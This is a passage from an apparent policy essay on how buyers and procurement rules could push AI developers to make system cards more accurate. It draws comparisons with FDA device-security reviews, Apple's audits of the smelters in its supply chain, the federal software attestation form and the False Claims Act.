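They also objected to vague wording. They repeatedly wrote that a manufacturer had provided only a "high level description" of a security measure, so they could not judge whether it was good enough. For instance, a manufacturer might say that the device used passwords without giving the rules for choosing them. A developer who wrote in a system card that a model "was extensively tested" would probably get the same response.

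The questions about security testing would be especially useful to ask AI developers. Reviewers asked whether the testers were independent, what they had examined, how long they had spent and what they had found. System cards often leave out these details about outside evaluators.

Espinosa's figures come from one company's clients and only from letters that raised security problems, so they can't show how common such problems are. They also don't show what the manufacturers replied or whether the replies were true. No study seems to have compared the accuracy of device makers' SBOMs before and after the law required them. The SBOMs have probably become more detailed, though, because a manufacturer that ignores the reviewers' questions may be unable to sell its device.

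### What happened when Apple dropped smelters

Large electronics companies have put pressure on the smelters that process their metals by refusing to buy. According to Digital Trends, 44 per cent of the smelters and refiners that supplied Apple were taking part in an audit programme in 2013. The share later reached 88 per cent, or 199 out of 225. Apple reported that 2023 was the ninth year in a row in which every smelter and refiner it had identified took part in an audit.

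Apple backed its requests with the threat of removal from its supply chain. Apple's *2020 Conflict Minerals Report* states that the company had removed 146 smelters and refiners of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold since 2009, more than half of them gold refiners. Apple (2025) put the total at 203 in a later supply-chain report.

Jeff Williams, who ran Apple's supply chain, said the company could have bought from a few approved smelters and declared itself conflict-free, but that this would have had little effect on the ground. Apple instead tried to persuade as many smelters as possible to accept audits. By the time Williams spoke, it had dropped 35 that refused. A company that buys AI models faces a similar choice. If it switches to a developer with a better system card, it will have better paperwork, but the developer it left may not change anything unless other customers leave too.

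Audits spread well beyond Apple's suppliers. By 2021, more than 75 per cent of the world's known smelters and refiners of the four metals had passed one, according to The Sentry (2021), a group that investigates who profits from war. The industry had only set up its audit programmes in the early 2010s. Buyers also got more answers from their direct suppliers. GamesIndustry.biz's *Industry shows zero improvement on conflict minerals sourcing* notes that only 31 per cent of Disney's suppliers returned its survey in 2013. In the latest filings the article reviewed, most companies that gave a response rate were at or near 100 per cent.

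The gains were uneven. GamesIndustry.biz found that the share of approved smelters had risen for years at most of the companies it followed, then fell at several of them. In a later set of reports, Microsoft's share rose from 65 to 87 per cent while Sony's fell to 69 per cent, its lowest since 2014, according to TechSpot. GameStop reported that all 205 of its smelters were conflict-free, up from 19 a year earlier. GameStop had probably learned more about its suppliers or changed what it counted, since so many smelters are unlikely to have reformed in one year.

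All these figures measure whether smelters passed audits, which is easier to establish than where their metal came from. In its 2020 report, Apple said it had found no reasonable basis for concluding that any of its 243 smelters and refiners had financed armed groups. Apple may well have been right, but false tags on ore can mislead a smelter's auditor too.

Smelters may also lose interest in audits when their customers do. *A nugget about conflict minerals reporting* (Posner, 2019) quotes a consultancy, Elm Sustainability, which said that more smelters had chosen to skip audits because they were "not hearing enough about it from their customers". Elm, which sells advice on such reporting, gave no figures. It suspected that customers had relaxed after the Securities and Exchange Commission eased its enforcement in 2017, but Posner pointed out that about 80 per cent of companies were still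 filing the longer report. Even so, Elm's explanation makes commercial sense, because a smelter has to keep paying for audits and gets little in return if few customers care.

### Why a fixed statement is harder to dodge

The US government has tried to hold software companies accountable for what they tell it. In September 2022 the Biden administration decided that companies selling software to federal agencies should sign a statement that they had followed certain secure development practices. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

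A company filling in the AI FactSheet chooses its own words, so it can be vague. The government wrote the statement on the federal form, so a company could either sign it truthfully, sign it falsely, or refuse to sign and explain why. An AI buyer could write a similar statement: "We ran every test in our safety framework on the version you are buying, and we have published every result." A developer that had skipped a test would find it much harder to sign this than "we take safety seriously".

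Signing a false statement can also be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, the federal government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The Act also covers companies that deliberately avoid learning the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which matters for safety reports because employees often know a statement is false years before any outsider could find out. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, discusses enforcement under the Act alongside the FDA's security rules for medical devices.

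To win such a case, the government has to show that the false statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision to pay. If officials collect a form but pay without reading it, the company can argue that nothing in it mattered to them. A buyer that wants to be able to punish a false report should therefore state in the contract that the purchase depends on the report.

### The government makes its form optional

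In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped requiring the form. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) told federal agencies that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and had put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and decide how to check that it is safe. They may keep using the form, and their contracts may require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request.

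The change was not a great surprise. The administration had already withdrawn a plan to add the form to the general federal purchasing rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes, and many people in the industry took that as a sign that the change was coming.

Vought has a point about compliance. The modern slavery statements and SBOMs described earlier often met the formal requirements but left out what readers most needed. A signature alone doesn't make software secure, and an agency that runs power plants may need different evidence from one that runs a website.

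The complaint about the burden is weaker. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for the software industry group SAFECode, Lipner reported that the group's members had not found the form "especially burdensome". Their main concern was that it covered only some of the practices in the government's own standard. Companies with well-run security programmes would almost certainly meet the whole standard anyway. An industry group usually has more reason to exaggerate a burden than to play it down, so SAFECode's account is fairly strong evidence, but smaller companies may have found the form harder.

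The government has given up some of its power as a buyer by leaving the decision to each agency. A software company that wants any federal business has to accept a rule that applies to every agency. If only one small agency insists on the form, the company can decide the contract isn't worth the trouble. The GovAI Coalition, by contrast, has been getting hundreds of small buyers to ask the same questions.

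### Why AI buyers are in a weak position

Apple could drop a smelter because it had more than 200 others, all selling much the same metal. A company that needs one of the most capable AI models has only a few developers to choose from. Their models differ, and the company's staff may have spent months building products around one of them. A developer can therefore refuse a request for more information with less fear of losing the customer. Few buyers of AI also matter as much to a developer as Apple, one of the world's largest electronics companies, did to a smelter.

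Many buyers never deal with the developer. Some of the vendors in the FactSheet study had built their products on models such as GPT-4. When a city asked about the training data, they said they could not answer because the developer had not told them. One participant suggested adding standard options to the form for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". That would save work, but the city would still learn only what the developer had chosen to publish. The city pays a vendor with perhaps 20 employees, which is itself a small customer of the developer.

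Buyers may also lack the expertise to judge the reports. The FDA has specialists who read applications and ask for missing details, while a city may have one privacy officer for all its software. The vendors and officials whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed accepted that many agencies could not interpret a detailed technical answer if they got one. Agencies often rely instead on certificates for security and management practices, but no equally established certificate covers whether a model is biased or suits a particular job.

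Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has ever lost a sale because of a poor system card. Customers seldom publish their reasons for choosing a supplier, and a developer that lost a sale has no reason to publicize it. A large company's lawyers may well ask the developer searching questions in private, but other readers of the card will not learn the answers.

Buyers are likely to press hardest about problems that would cost them money. In the 2025 transparency index, developers scored far higher on safeguards for businesses that build on their models than on the make-up of their training data. This may be partly because those businesses need to know how to stop their chatbots from insulting people. They have much less need to know whether a novelist's book was in the training data, unless they fear being sued too.

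A city saves on staff by using a chatbot, but residents suffer if it gives them wrong advice about their benefits. They can at least complain to the city or vote against the mayor. An insurer that covered the city against claims over wrong advice would also have a reason to ask how well the chatbot had performed in tests.

The buyer may have no connection to the victims of the most serious dangers. A bank that uses a model to write software gains almost nothing from an accurate report on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer's tests were poor, the bank would probably get the same software at the same price. Customers could do a lot to improve what system cards say about reliability and privacy, but they have little reason of their own to demand the truth about the catastrophic risks that California's law was written to cover.
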